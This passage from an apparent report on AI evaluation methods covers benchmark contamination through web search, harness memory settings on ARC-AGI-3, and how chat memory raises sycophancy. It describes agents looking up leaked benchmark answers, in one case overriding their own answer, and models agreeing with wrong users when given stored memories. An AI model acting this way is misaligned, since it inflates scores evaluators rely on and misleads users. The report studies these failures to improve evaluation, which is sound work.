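| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

The average fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. The models lost about three-quarters of what they could answer without searching, even if they could already give every correct answer in the second column.

The search logs help explain this. More than half of the queries came from the model's own ideas rather than from a retrieved page. When these searches found no support, the models often just reworded the query, and they didn't reliably go back to a plausible answer. Even when the supporting documents were available in tests, four models used the evidence they had retrieved only 25% to 32% of the time.

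Some of the drop may come from guessing. Without tools, a model can do little but guess, and a lucky guess in any of four attempts counts as a success. After a failed search, the model may guess less often or give no answer. Many users would prefer that, but it earns no credit on the benchmark. The web also usually has at least one page that supports an answer, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how models perform in ordinary searches.

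This experiment removed true pages without adding false ones. Outdated pages are a separate problem, which LiveBrowseComp largely avoids. It excludes questions whose answers might change during the 90 days, such as box-office totals and league standings, because a benchmark needs stable answers. But answers to questions about news, health advice or elections often do change. A page can be accurate when published and wrong a month later, and a model that repeats it will give a wrong answer while citing a real source. A high score on stable facts is weak evidence that a model handles outdated pages well.

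A correct page can also mislead a model temporarily. Wang and colleagues' agent sometimes found a multiple-choice question on a website that listed the options in a different order. The agent first copied the wrong letter, then often corrected itself after a turn or two. If a token limit had stopped the agent before it corrected itself, the scorer would have recorded a wrong answer.

Factual errors remain common even when search works normally. OpenAI checked the claims that several of its models made on real ChatGPT traffic with browsing enabled.

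| Model (browsing on) | Incorrect claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

With browsing on, gpt-5-thinking made roughly one wrong claim in every three answers, and o3 made roughly one in every answer. These models date from 2025 or earlier, but they show how much error rates can differ between models that all have search. The figures don't measure how many errors search prevents or causes. That would take a second run on the same prompts with browsing off.

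### Finding the test's answers online

Most benchmarks are public, so a model that searches for help with a test question may find the question and its answer. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) measured this with three Perplexity agents in May and June 2025. It counted a question as contaminated if the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. That happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of questions in the factual test SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. In one HLE transcript, an agent worked out its own answer but then gave a different one that it found in a copy of the dataset.

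Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated questions, and accuracy fell by about 15%. Even if that means 15 percentage points, the total HLE score would fall by only about half a point (15 × 0.034). Turning search on roughly tripled one agent's HLE score, so copies on Hugging Face explain very little of what search added.

Blocking one site doesn't remove copies of its content on other sites. When Han and colleagues excluded all pages published after each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were again lower than with unrestricted search. The drop may come partly from losing those copies and partly from losing useful newer pages.

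When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and reran the contaminated GPQA questions, one agent's accuracy on them fell. Without the rerun, the leaks would have looked harmless, because the agents did no better on contaminated questions than on the others, possibly because the contaminated questions were harder.

Wang and colleagues ran an agent called Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and looked for leaked answers on any website. A second language model read the pages the agent retrieved and judged whether they revealed the answer. The last column below comes from their counts.

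| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Questions where the agent found the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92.0% | 94.9% | 8% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3% |
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 3% |
| HLE, 149 medical questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 1% |

MedXpertQA gives the best evidence that search can help without leaks. With search, the agent gained 12 points, or about 300 of the 2,450 questions, but it found leaked answers to only 23. The judge probably missed a few leaks, but not nearly enough to explain the gain, since it caught 83% of leaks on the benchmark where people checked for misses. On MedMCQA, which is older and widely copied, leaks could explain much more of the gain.

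The paper reports that contamination inflated scores by up to 4%. That figure appears to come from HLE, where the agent scored 24.8% overall but 20.8% on the questions for which its search results showed no sign of a benchmark. These two scores again cover different sets of questions. The agent found leaked answers to only 3 of the 149 questions, which limits their direct effect to 2 points unless the judge missed other leaked answers.

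Frequent leakage may inflate a score only slightly. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. Its score was 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have added much.

The leakage rate also depends on the search engine. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to those 100 questions. But on PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed articles, its leakage rate was 78%.

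Developers have started to correct their own scores for leaks. In 2026, Anthropic revised Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp results after an improved detector flagged 11 "unintended solutions" in a run with several agents. The company blocked the leaking pages and reran those questions. The model still got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic also found 11 such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which still got 5 right in the rerun, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

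In the single-agent runs, Anthropic marked the newly flagged answers as wrong without rerunning them. This takes less compute but tends to overcorrect, because a model that found a leaked answer might have solved the question anyway. Marking all 11 of Opus 4.6's answers wrong would have lowered its score by 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

For Mythos Preview's HLE run with tools, Anthropic also blocked the model from searching or opening sites known to discuss the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 then reviewed every transcript, and answers confirmed to have been looked up were counted as wrong. Reviewing transcripts can catch looked-up answers that a block list misses, such as the benchmark answers Kapoor and colleagues saw agents look up.

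### What each condition can show

One objection to testing without search is that people normally use AI models with it. When a doctor or lawyer asks a chat product a question, the model can use its tools to answer, so a test without tools may understate the quality of that answer. OpenAI makes a similar argument about agents. It asks evaluators of its models to run at least a baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because users are likely to rely on that kind of interface.

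This is a good reason to test models with search, but not to count test answers they find online. Users' questions rarely have an answer key on the web, so a model that scores well by finding answer keys won't do as well on those questions. OpenAI recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, and Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents mainly on benchmarks designed for finding information.

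Each condition supports a different claim:

| Condition | What the score can show |
|---|---|
| No tools | How much the model can answer from memory and reasoning |
| Code execution without web access | How well it solves problems when it can calculate and test its ideas |
| Live search, with known copies blocked and transcripts checked | How well the model and that search engine answered the questions on that date |
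| Search over a fixed set of documents | How models compare when they can all find the same evidence |
| Live search for recent, obscure facts | How well the model finds information it doesn't already have |
| Search with the supporting documents removed | Whether the model keeps a correct answer when its searches fail |

A fixed set of documents makes a comparison repeatable, but a model that already knows many of the answers still has an advantage. To claim that one model searches better than another, an evaluator also needs both models' scores without tools, at the same thinking level.

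## What the model keeps between the steps of one task

An AI agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a task, and the harness determines how much of the earlier work the model can still access at each step. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, changing this setting raised one model's score from 13% to 38% and another model's best score from 63% to almost 100%. It also nearly eliminated the effect of thinking level on the second model's score. Saved memory, which carries facts from one chat to another, is a separate feature.

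### How a harness rebuilds the context

A model keeps nothing between API calls, so at each step the harness either rebuilds the context or has the provider restore a stored one. At step 60 of a game, the context could include the instructions, the 59 earlier screens and moves, and the text and private reasoning the model produced for each move.

The model's private reasoning is the easiest part to lose because providers often don't show it. A harness that saves only the visible text loses the reasoning after every step. To keep it, the harness has to use a feature of the provider's API. With OpenAI's Responses API, the harness sends the ID of the previous response, and OpenAI restores the reasoning. Claude models return their reasoning in "thinking blocks", which look empty by default, and the harness has to send these blocks back unchanged.

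A long task also produces more text than the context can hold. If a model works out on move 5 of a game that clicking a red square turns a bar, the harness determines whether it still has that rule when it needs it again on move 60.

| Policy | Is the rule still in the context on move 60? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Rolling truncation: delete the oldest messages once the history passes a limit | Only if the history is still under the limit | The earliest discoveries go first |
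| Notes: carry forward what the model writes in its visible replies | If the model wrote the rule down and, in a long game, kept copying it | The model has to guess what it will need later |
| Retained reasoning with compaction: keep the private reasoning, and replace a long history with a summary | Yes until the first compaction, and after that if the summary includes it | Outsiders can't read the reasoning, and each provider has its own version |

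A harness can combine these policies. The official ARC-AGI-3 harness uses the first two together.

### The ARC-AGI-3 games

ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the player learned on earlier ones. There are 25 public games, 55 "semi-private" games that ARC Prize uses for official scores, and 55 more for its competition.

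The score depends on how many actions the model takes. For each level it completes, it gets a credit of

(human baseline actions / model's actions)²

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the baseline. If the human baseline is 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25% and a model that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth only 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. ARC Prize also ends a run when the model has used five times the median human number of actions on a level.

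Forgetting can therefore sharply lower a model's score. A model that has to rediscover a rule and takes twice as many actions as a person loses three-quarters of the credit for that level. If it never gets past the first of five levels, it can earn at most about 7% of the credit for the game.

The official system prompt tells the model that its "entire reply will be carried to the next turn", so the model can leave notes for itself. But the harness deletes the oldest messages when the history exceeds 175,000 characters. Each grid has 4,096 cells and takes at least that many characters, so the context can hold no more than 42 grids. If a move triggers an animation, it adds several grids at once, so the context holds fewer moves. People take about 50 actions to complete one level of a public game, and some runs produce more than 700 grids.

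### OpenAI's experiment with two settings

Scores in the official harness started out very low, with the best model at 0.5% in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. ARC Prize examined 160 replays and reasoning records to find out why. One common failure was finishing a level without learning how the game worked. GPT-5.5 would also mention the right idea but not act on it, and go back to comparing the game with Tetris or Pong. ARC Prize attributed these failures to the models.

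OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) examines attempts by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and attributes much of the confusion to the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its recent moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Truncation also removed the older moves.

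OpenAI ran the public games again through its Responses API, with retained reasoning and compaction.

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness, ARC Prize's published score | 55 semi-private | 7.8% |
| Official harness | 25 public | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 25 public | 38.3% |

The last two rows can be compared because they use the same games. The score nearly tripled, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%.

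Because the formula squares the ratio of actions, a model could roughly triple its score by completing the same levels with 41% fewer actions. But GPT-5.6 Sol did get further in at least one game. With the new settings, it completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

The average gain of 25 points is unlikely to be due to chance, although a few lucky runs can move an average over only 25 games. Even if the change in score varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error of the average change would be only 8 points.

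It is harder to say which setting was responsible, because OpenAI gives figures only for retained reasoning and compaction together. It reports that retained reasoning led to less thinking before each move and more consistent strategies, and that compaction then raised the score further while using fewer tokens. The context limit also changed, from 175,000 characters to 175,000 tokens, although OpenAI says these are nearly the same for text that is mostly grids.

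Lost reasoning doesn't explain every failure that ARC Prize found in May. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then applied the same theory to the second level and got stuck. Better memory wouldn't have helped, because the model had kept its theory between levels.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next flagship model with two harnesses. One was the official harness, which ARC Prize now calls the Standard harness. The other was the Provider Adapter, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction in long games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and costs on the semi-private games at all six thinking levels. The last column is the difference between the two harnesses' scores.

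| Thinking level | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain from the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 | 35.9 points |
| Xhigh | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 | 39.1 points |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 | 45.1 points |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 | 59.8 points |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 | 80.5 points |
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 | 61.5 points |

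Changing the thinking level moves the score by about 45 points under the Standard harness, from 17.5% to 62.7%, but by only about 3 points under the Provider Adapter. An evaluator's conclusion about how much thinking level matters on these games would therefore depend on which harness they used. The effect of the harness also depends on the thinking level, ranging from 36 to 81 points.

One reason for this interaction is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to redo it on every move, and a higher thinking level gives it more room to do so. The adapter scores are also so close to 100% that extra thinking can barely raise them. On harder games, thinking level might matter under the adapter too. The order of the adapter scores means little, since a single game is worth 1.8 points and ARC Prize bases each score on one run.

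Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 17.7 points lower at "low" than with no thinking. That gap is equivalent to full marks on almost ten of the 55 games, which is a lot to put down to chance alone. ARC Prize doesn't explain it. With thinking off, the model may do its working in the visible reply, which the harness carries forward. At "low", some of that working may move into private reasoning, which the harness deletes. Under the adapter, which keeps both the reply and the reasoning, "low" scored slightly higher than "none". Comparing the length of Astra's visible notes at the two levels would be a simple test of this explanation.

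The max level was the cheapest under both harnesses, even though more thinking usually costs more. This is probably because each extra move requires another call with the history attached, so a model that solves a game in fewer moves can save more than it spends on thinking. The six adapter runs cost about $118,000 in total, roughly half of the $240,000 for the six Standard runs.

Counting the public games, Astra solved 167 of the 480 combinations of game and thinking level (80 games at six levels) under both harnesses. On those 167, the adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens. These savings were therefore measured only on the roughly one-third of combinations that were easiest for the model.

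The Standard result is also evidence that notes can work well if the model writes good ones. Astra scored 62.7% with the same kind of harness in which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Astra developed a shorthand for its notes, and in one game it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to two colored mechanisms.

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the two scores often compared in news coverage, Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, come from different harnesses. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra scores 55 points higher than Sol, not 92. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no thinking than it did at max with the Standard harness.

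### Scores from October and November

Several more models have since come close to a perfect score. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon under both harnesses. Claude Fable 5.2's adapter score below comes from ARC Prize's *Results* page, which doesn't name the harness, but the score is too high to have come from the Standard harness.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
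|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Faisal gives Fable 5.2's Standard score as 81.2%, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79%. Fable 5.2 leads under the Standard harness by either figure, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads under the adapter.

The adapter scores are now too close together to be much help in identifying the best model. The Standard scores still differ by about 30 points, but part of that difference reflects how well each model performs without its private reasoning, which most users would never ask it to do.

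ARC Prize's results page gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per release. On that page, OpenAI's scores rise from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 to 99.95% for GPT-6, which is the same mixed comparison that Constantin criticized.

### The dispute over the official harness

OpenAI argues that a test should match the way people use its models. It trains the models with their earlier reasoning available, and both ChatGPT and Codex retain reasoning and use compaction. It therefore recommends comparing models on tests that use the same settings. OpenAI says it had traced low scores on another public benchmark to a generic harness that dropped the reasoning.

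ARC Prize replies that the two harnesses measure different things. It uses the Standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and it believes a future AI with general human-level ability should be able to solve the games that way. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Since September, its policy has been to report both scores and label them separately.

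Early tests gave ARC Prize good reason to be wary of special harnesses. Researchers built harnesses after seeing three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried them on the rest. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that such a score partly measures the people who designed the harness.

Unlike harnesses built for a benchmark, retained reasoning and compaction weren't developed by OpenAI for the ARC-AGI-3 games. François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted this distinction in a response quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but accepted general settings if they are available to all API users. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons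 less equal, but he considers this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome. OpenAI advertised the 99.9% when it launched Astra, and it sells the API that provides these settings. It published its July experiment five days after Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%. ARC Prize designed both the benchmark and the Standard harness, and a benchmark gets more attention while models do badly on it. ARC Prize also accepts donations from AI labs, though it says donors have no influence over its tests.

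OpenAI has the better argument about what the low scores meant. A person playing these games remembers their plans from one move to the next, and ARC Prize aims to test people and AI systems by the same procedure. A harness that deletes a model's plans after each move departs from that aim. The 7.8% score was a poor guide to how GPT-5.6 Sol would perform in a product that keeps its plans.

ARC Prize has the better argument about comparisons between companies. Outsiders can read the notes in a Standard run, but they can't inspect the reasoning a provider stores or check whether two providers' compaction features preserve similar information. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also acknowledges that a model could use tools behind the API without the tester knowing. Two adapter scores may therefore reflect differences that only the providers can see.

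The Decoder compared two scores obtained under different settings. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Opus 5's 30.2%, but Sol played the public games at the max level in OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5's score was an official one. ARC Prize reports in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) that it tested the model only at the high level because time was short.

The difference in games is hard to correct for because ARC Prize's own documents conflict on which games are harder. According to the paper, the public games are easier than the private ones by design, but the current testing policy describes them as harder than the semi-private ones. With the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description.

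### Keeping the history in files

A harness can also store the whole history outside the context and let the model search it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that saves every screen and move to a log file. When the model's planned moves run out, the harness starts a new conversation. The model then searches the log, runs programs to test its ideas and writes its next moves to another file. This keeps the context short without permanently deleting anything.

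With this harness, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% on 25 games, compared with its official score of 30.2%. The model also got tools for running code, which the official harness doesn't provide, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. The Strands team was also testing its own software.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The same model had scored 13.3% on the same games in the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. But Zeng and colleagues took every game that scored below 80, reran it at a higher thinking level, and kept the better result, which favors lucky runs. ARC Prize hasn't verified the score.

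### Compaction in cybersecurity tests

Losing the early part of a task can also affect the results of safety tests. An agent breaking into a simulated network may find a password on one machine and need it a hundred commands later. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 did better on its internal cyber ranges when the harness used compaction. Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, this comparison concerns compaction specifically, but OpenAI doesn't say how large the gain was.

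OpenAI concludes that a harness without compaction will underestimate what some models can do. In a puzzle game, this produces a low score, but in a test of whether a model can attack a network, it could lead evaluators to conclude that the model lacks a dangerous ability when it had only lost the information it needed. OpenAI also notes that harnesses built for longer work may change which kinds of unintended behavior evaluators need to watch for.

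### When reasoning disappears without an error

An evaluator can set up a harness to retain reasoning and still lose it. Each Claude thinking block records which model produced it, and some models can't read blocks from others. If a request contains a block that the model can't read, the API removes the block and the request succeeds anyway. Anthropic lists what happens when a conversation switches to or from Claude Opus 5.5:

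| Switch during a conversation | Does the new model get the earlier reasoning? |
|---|---|
| From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | Yes |
| From Sonnet 5.5 or Haiku 5.5 to Opus 5.5 | Only on Anthropic's own API and one Google Cloud service |
| From any Fable or Mythos model to Opus 5.5 | No |
| From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2 | Only on Anthropic's own API and one Google Cloud service |
| From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 | Only on Anthropic's own API |
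| From Opus 5.5 to any other model | No |

A test can switch models without the evaluator planning it. Opus 5.5 has safety filters for cybersecurity and biology, and a developer can set the API to retry a declined request on another model. In a long cybersecurity test, the second model might then continue without the reasoning from earlier steps. If the evaluator reports the result under the first model's name, the score reflects both the change of model and the lost reasoning.

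The API also checks whether anything before a thinking block has changed since the model wrote it, including the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages. A failed check may or may not produce an error. Rolling truncation changes that earlier text whenever it deletes a message, so it can interfere with the reasoning attached to the remaining messages. Anthropic advises developers to add to a conversation without editing what came before. Under certain conditions, its compaction feature keeps the reasoning in recent turns valid.

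When Opus 5.5 writes a short comment between tool calls, the API returns it in a thinking block, with the text hidden by default. A harness that builds its notes only from ordinary text would therefore miss these comments, although it would save them from Opus 5.

To check whether the API has removed any reasoning because of a model switch, an evaluator can turn on a feature that lists the removed blocks in each response. An unexpected drop in billed input tokens after a switch may also be a sign, because Anthropic doesn't charge for removed blocks.

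## Saved memory, chat history and temporary chats

Chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry information from one chat into later ones. This can change the answers a tester gets and let one test question affect the next. In experiments, stored memories made several models much more likely to agree with a user who was wrong. There is little evidence on whether memory changes accuracy on ordinary questions.

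### How information moves between chats

The product stores text and adds some of it to the prompt of a later chat. The model itself keeps nothing when a chat ends.

The simplest form of saved memory is a list of facts. A user can tell Gemini "Remember that I don't own a car", and Gemini saves that as an entry, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. ChatGPT and Claude also save facts without being asked. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that Claude saves them during the chat, so it can use a new fact in the next conversation.

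A product can also keep a running summary. ChatGPT's current memory updates one continually, while its older version keeps separate items. A few organizations still have an older version of Claude's memory, which updates its summary every 24 hours. Under that version, a test completed in one afternoon might not be affected by its own earlier questions, but a test spread over a week would be.

The third method is to search past chats and retrieve the relevant parts. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT does this only when it is likely to improve the response, so memory may affect only some test questions. Memory can also change ChatGPT's web search queries, for example by adding the user's location. Two testers who ask the same question with search on may therefore get different web pages.

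According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), extracted system prompts suggest that these products usually insert a fixed set of memories at the start of each conversation. The model then reads a memory such as "The user is a nurse" as part of its instructions.

Testers can't fully check what a product has added. ChatGPT may list its sources under a reply, but OpenAI warns that the list can be incomplete. Gemini has a similar label, which Google says is occasionally wrong.

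Anthropic turns memory on by default for individual plans. Google began extending personalization from past chats to free Gemini users in February 2026, according to 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Past Chats’ personalization to free users* (2026). Anyone who tests a model in an ordinary chat on their own account is therefore probably testing it with memory.

### What a temporary chat switches off

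A temporary chat, which Anthropic calls an incognito chat, stays out of the user's chat history. Products differ in which stored settings they still apply to these chats.

| Type of chat | Uses existing memory? | Adds to memory? | Do custom instructions apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT temporary chat, Unpersonalized | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT temporary chat, Personalized | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude incognito chat | No | No | Yes |
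| Gemini temporary chat | No | No | Probably not |

ChatGPT users choose between the two options before sending the first message and can't switch later, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. OpenAI introduced this choice in late August 2026, as Notebookcheck reported. Before that, OpenAI told users of its Mac app that a temporary chat ignored memories but still followed custom instructions. "We used temporary chats" can therefore refer to three different setups, depending on the date and the option.

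Claude's incognito chats can still use the user's personal preferences and custom styles, which are Anthropic's versions of custom instructions. Anthropic's *Use incognito chats* also notes that in the newest version of the app, Claude can't create files or run code in these chats. Switching to incognito to remove memory may therefore also remove code execution, which could lower the score on a mathematics test. Users can also turn off memory for a single ordinary chat, but that chat stays in the history, where Claude can find it by searching from other chats.

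Google's help page *Use Gemini Apps* says that Gemini doesn't personalize responses in temporary chats, but it doesn't mention custom instructions. Elsewhere, Google lists "instructions for Gemini" as something it uses for personalization, so these probably don't apply in temporary chats either. A tester can check this in any product by saving an instruction such as "End every reply with the word blue" and seeing whether replies in a temporary chat follow it. *Use Gemini Apps* also says that temporary chats don't work with work or school accounts, but in June 2026 Google gave organizations a control for them that is on by default (Google, 2026).

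Several ordinary actions can undo a clean setup:

- Saving a temporary chat in ChatGPT turns it into a regular chat, which can then influence later ones. A tester who wants a transcript should copy the text instead.
- Deleting a test chat doesn't necessarily delete the memories that ChatGPT or Claude created from it.
- Turning off personalization for one Gemini chat protects that chat from earlier ones, but Google can still use it to personalize later chats.

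OpenAI also says that ChatGPT may use limited context from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations, even with personalization off. Earlier conversations may therefore affect a test of how ChatGPT responds to a user in crisis, even in an unpersonalized temporary chat.

### How one question affects the next

Memory causes two separate problems for a tester. It changes the answers, and it links trials that the usual statistics treat as independent.

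Suppose a tester asks a weak model how many days February 2100 will have, and it answers 29. The tester replies that the answer is 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The product saves this rule. In a new chat, the tester asks how many leap years there were from 1890 to 1910. The saved rule is now in the prompt, so the model leaves out 1900 and correctly answers four, instead of the five it would have given without the rule.

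Now suppose that the model has a 60% chance of getting each question right in a clean session, and that remembering the correction raises its chance on the second question to 95%. The tester corrects only wrong answers, so the chance of success on the second question is

0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 95% = 74%

The average for the two questions rises from 60% to 67%, although the model is the same. The trials are also no longer independent, because the model has a 95% chance of answering the second question correctly if it got the first one wrong, but only 60% if it got the first one right. If the tester reverses the order, the score on the February question may rise instead.

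Asking the same question several times has the same problem. If a tester corrects a wrong answer on the first of ten attempts and the product saves the correction, the other nine attempts measure whether the model can apply it, so the tester can't use them to estimate pass@k.

Even if memory doesn't change the average score, it can make the score much less certain. One account might have a stored preference for short answers that makes the model slightly worse at everything, while another has one that makes it slightly better. If the results of any two questions in the same account have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a score on n questions is larger than the usual formula gives by a factor of

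1 + (n − 1)ρ

For 100 questions and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 5.95. At 70% accuracy, the standard error rises from 4.6 points to 11.2, and the test is only as informative as one with 17 independent questions. The tester can't detect this from a single account, because the shared influence moves all its answers together. Miller found the same problem when many reading questions shared one passage.

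If a tester restores the same set of memories before every question, no question can affect the next, but the memories can still change every answer. Researchers have used this design to study how memories affect a model's answers.

### Memory and agreement with the user

Sycophancy means agreeing with the user against the evidence. Jain, Park and colleagues measured how sycophancy changes when a model has information about the user (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2026). For two weeks, 38 US college students used a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then used a model to condense each student's chats into a memory profile.

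The researchers tested five models on ten requests for personal advice, adapted from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, forum members had decided that the person was in the wrong. The researchers counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's full chats | Change with a memory profile |
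|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

The changes are regression estimates for participants who were neither men nor liberals, but the study found no significant differences by gender or politics.

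For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the complete chats it came from, so the information about the user probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The memory-profile condition also added an instruction to personalize the answer. Jain and colleagues suggest that such instructions may matter more than the user's history, but the effects of the instruction and the profile can't be separated in this experiment.

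Some of the effect may have nothing to do with the user. When the researchers gave the models unrelated conversations of the same length, sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama's results are the least reliable, because the researchers excluded 38% of the users' chat histories and 55% of the unrelated conversations after the model produced nonsense.

GPT-4o judged all the answers and agreed with the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time. The evidence against the user was only a forum's opinion, so the study shows that models became less critical but can't show that they got facts wrong.

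In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini explained political topics, and participants rated how closely the explanations matched their own views. Including a participant's chats in the context improved the match only if the model could work out the participant's views.

PersistBench tested a wider range of models, 18 in all, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each sample has a question, plus a system prompt containing 4 to 16 made-up memories. In the 200 sycophancy samples, the memories include a belief or trait of the user that shouldn't affect the answer. Another 200 samples test for leakage, where a memory from one part of the user's life affects an unrelated answer. In the last 100, the model needs the memories to answer well.

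The median failure rate was about 98% for sycophancy and 53% for leakage. GPT-5.2 did best on both, with 59% and 4%. These rates are high partly because a model failed a sample if any of its three answers was bad. On the first answer alone, the medians would be about 87% and 28%.

To find out how much of the sycophancy came from memory, Pulipaka and colleagues ran five of the models on the same 200 questions without the memories. The average failure rate was still about 30%. The judge could see the memories in both conditions, so it may have marked some answers as sycophantic because they happened to match a belief the model hadn't seen. Even so, the control shows that memory caused most but not all of the failures.

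Another control shows that the content of the memories matters. On 50 samples of each kind, the researchers replaced each question's memories with those from a different sample. Sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%.

Pulipaka and colleagues say that their sycophancy samples approximate the risk in real use, but this is hard to reconcile with how they made the samples. Their search procedure generated many combinations of memories and questions and favored those that made models fail. The benchmark shows that memories can have a strong effect, but a 98% failure rate on selected samples doesn't establish how often memory distorts ordinary answers, and that rate could be far lower.

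### Which parts of a conversation the memory system keeps

In both of those studies, the researchers wrote the memories or used one method to extract them. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) compared Mem0, MemOS and Zep, three commercial memory systems that developers can add to any model. A language model played a user who explained a misconception to an assistant. The memory system processed the conversation, and a model then answered a question on the same subject in a new session.

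The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the medical parts of the knowledge test MMLU, and a set of moral dilemmas with two options. The study measured how often a model that had been right without any history switched to the user's wrong answer. These are the results for GPT-5.2:

| What the model received | Science and medicine: accuracy | Science and medicine: switched | Moral dilemmas: accuracy | Moral dilemmas: switched |
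|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 1.3% | 94.8% | 1.0% |
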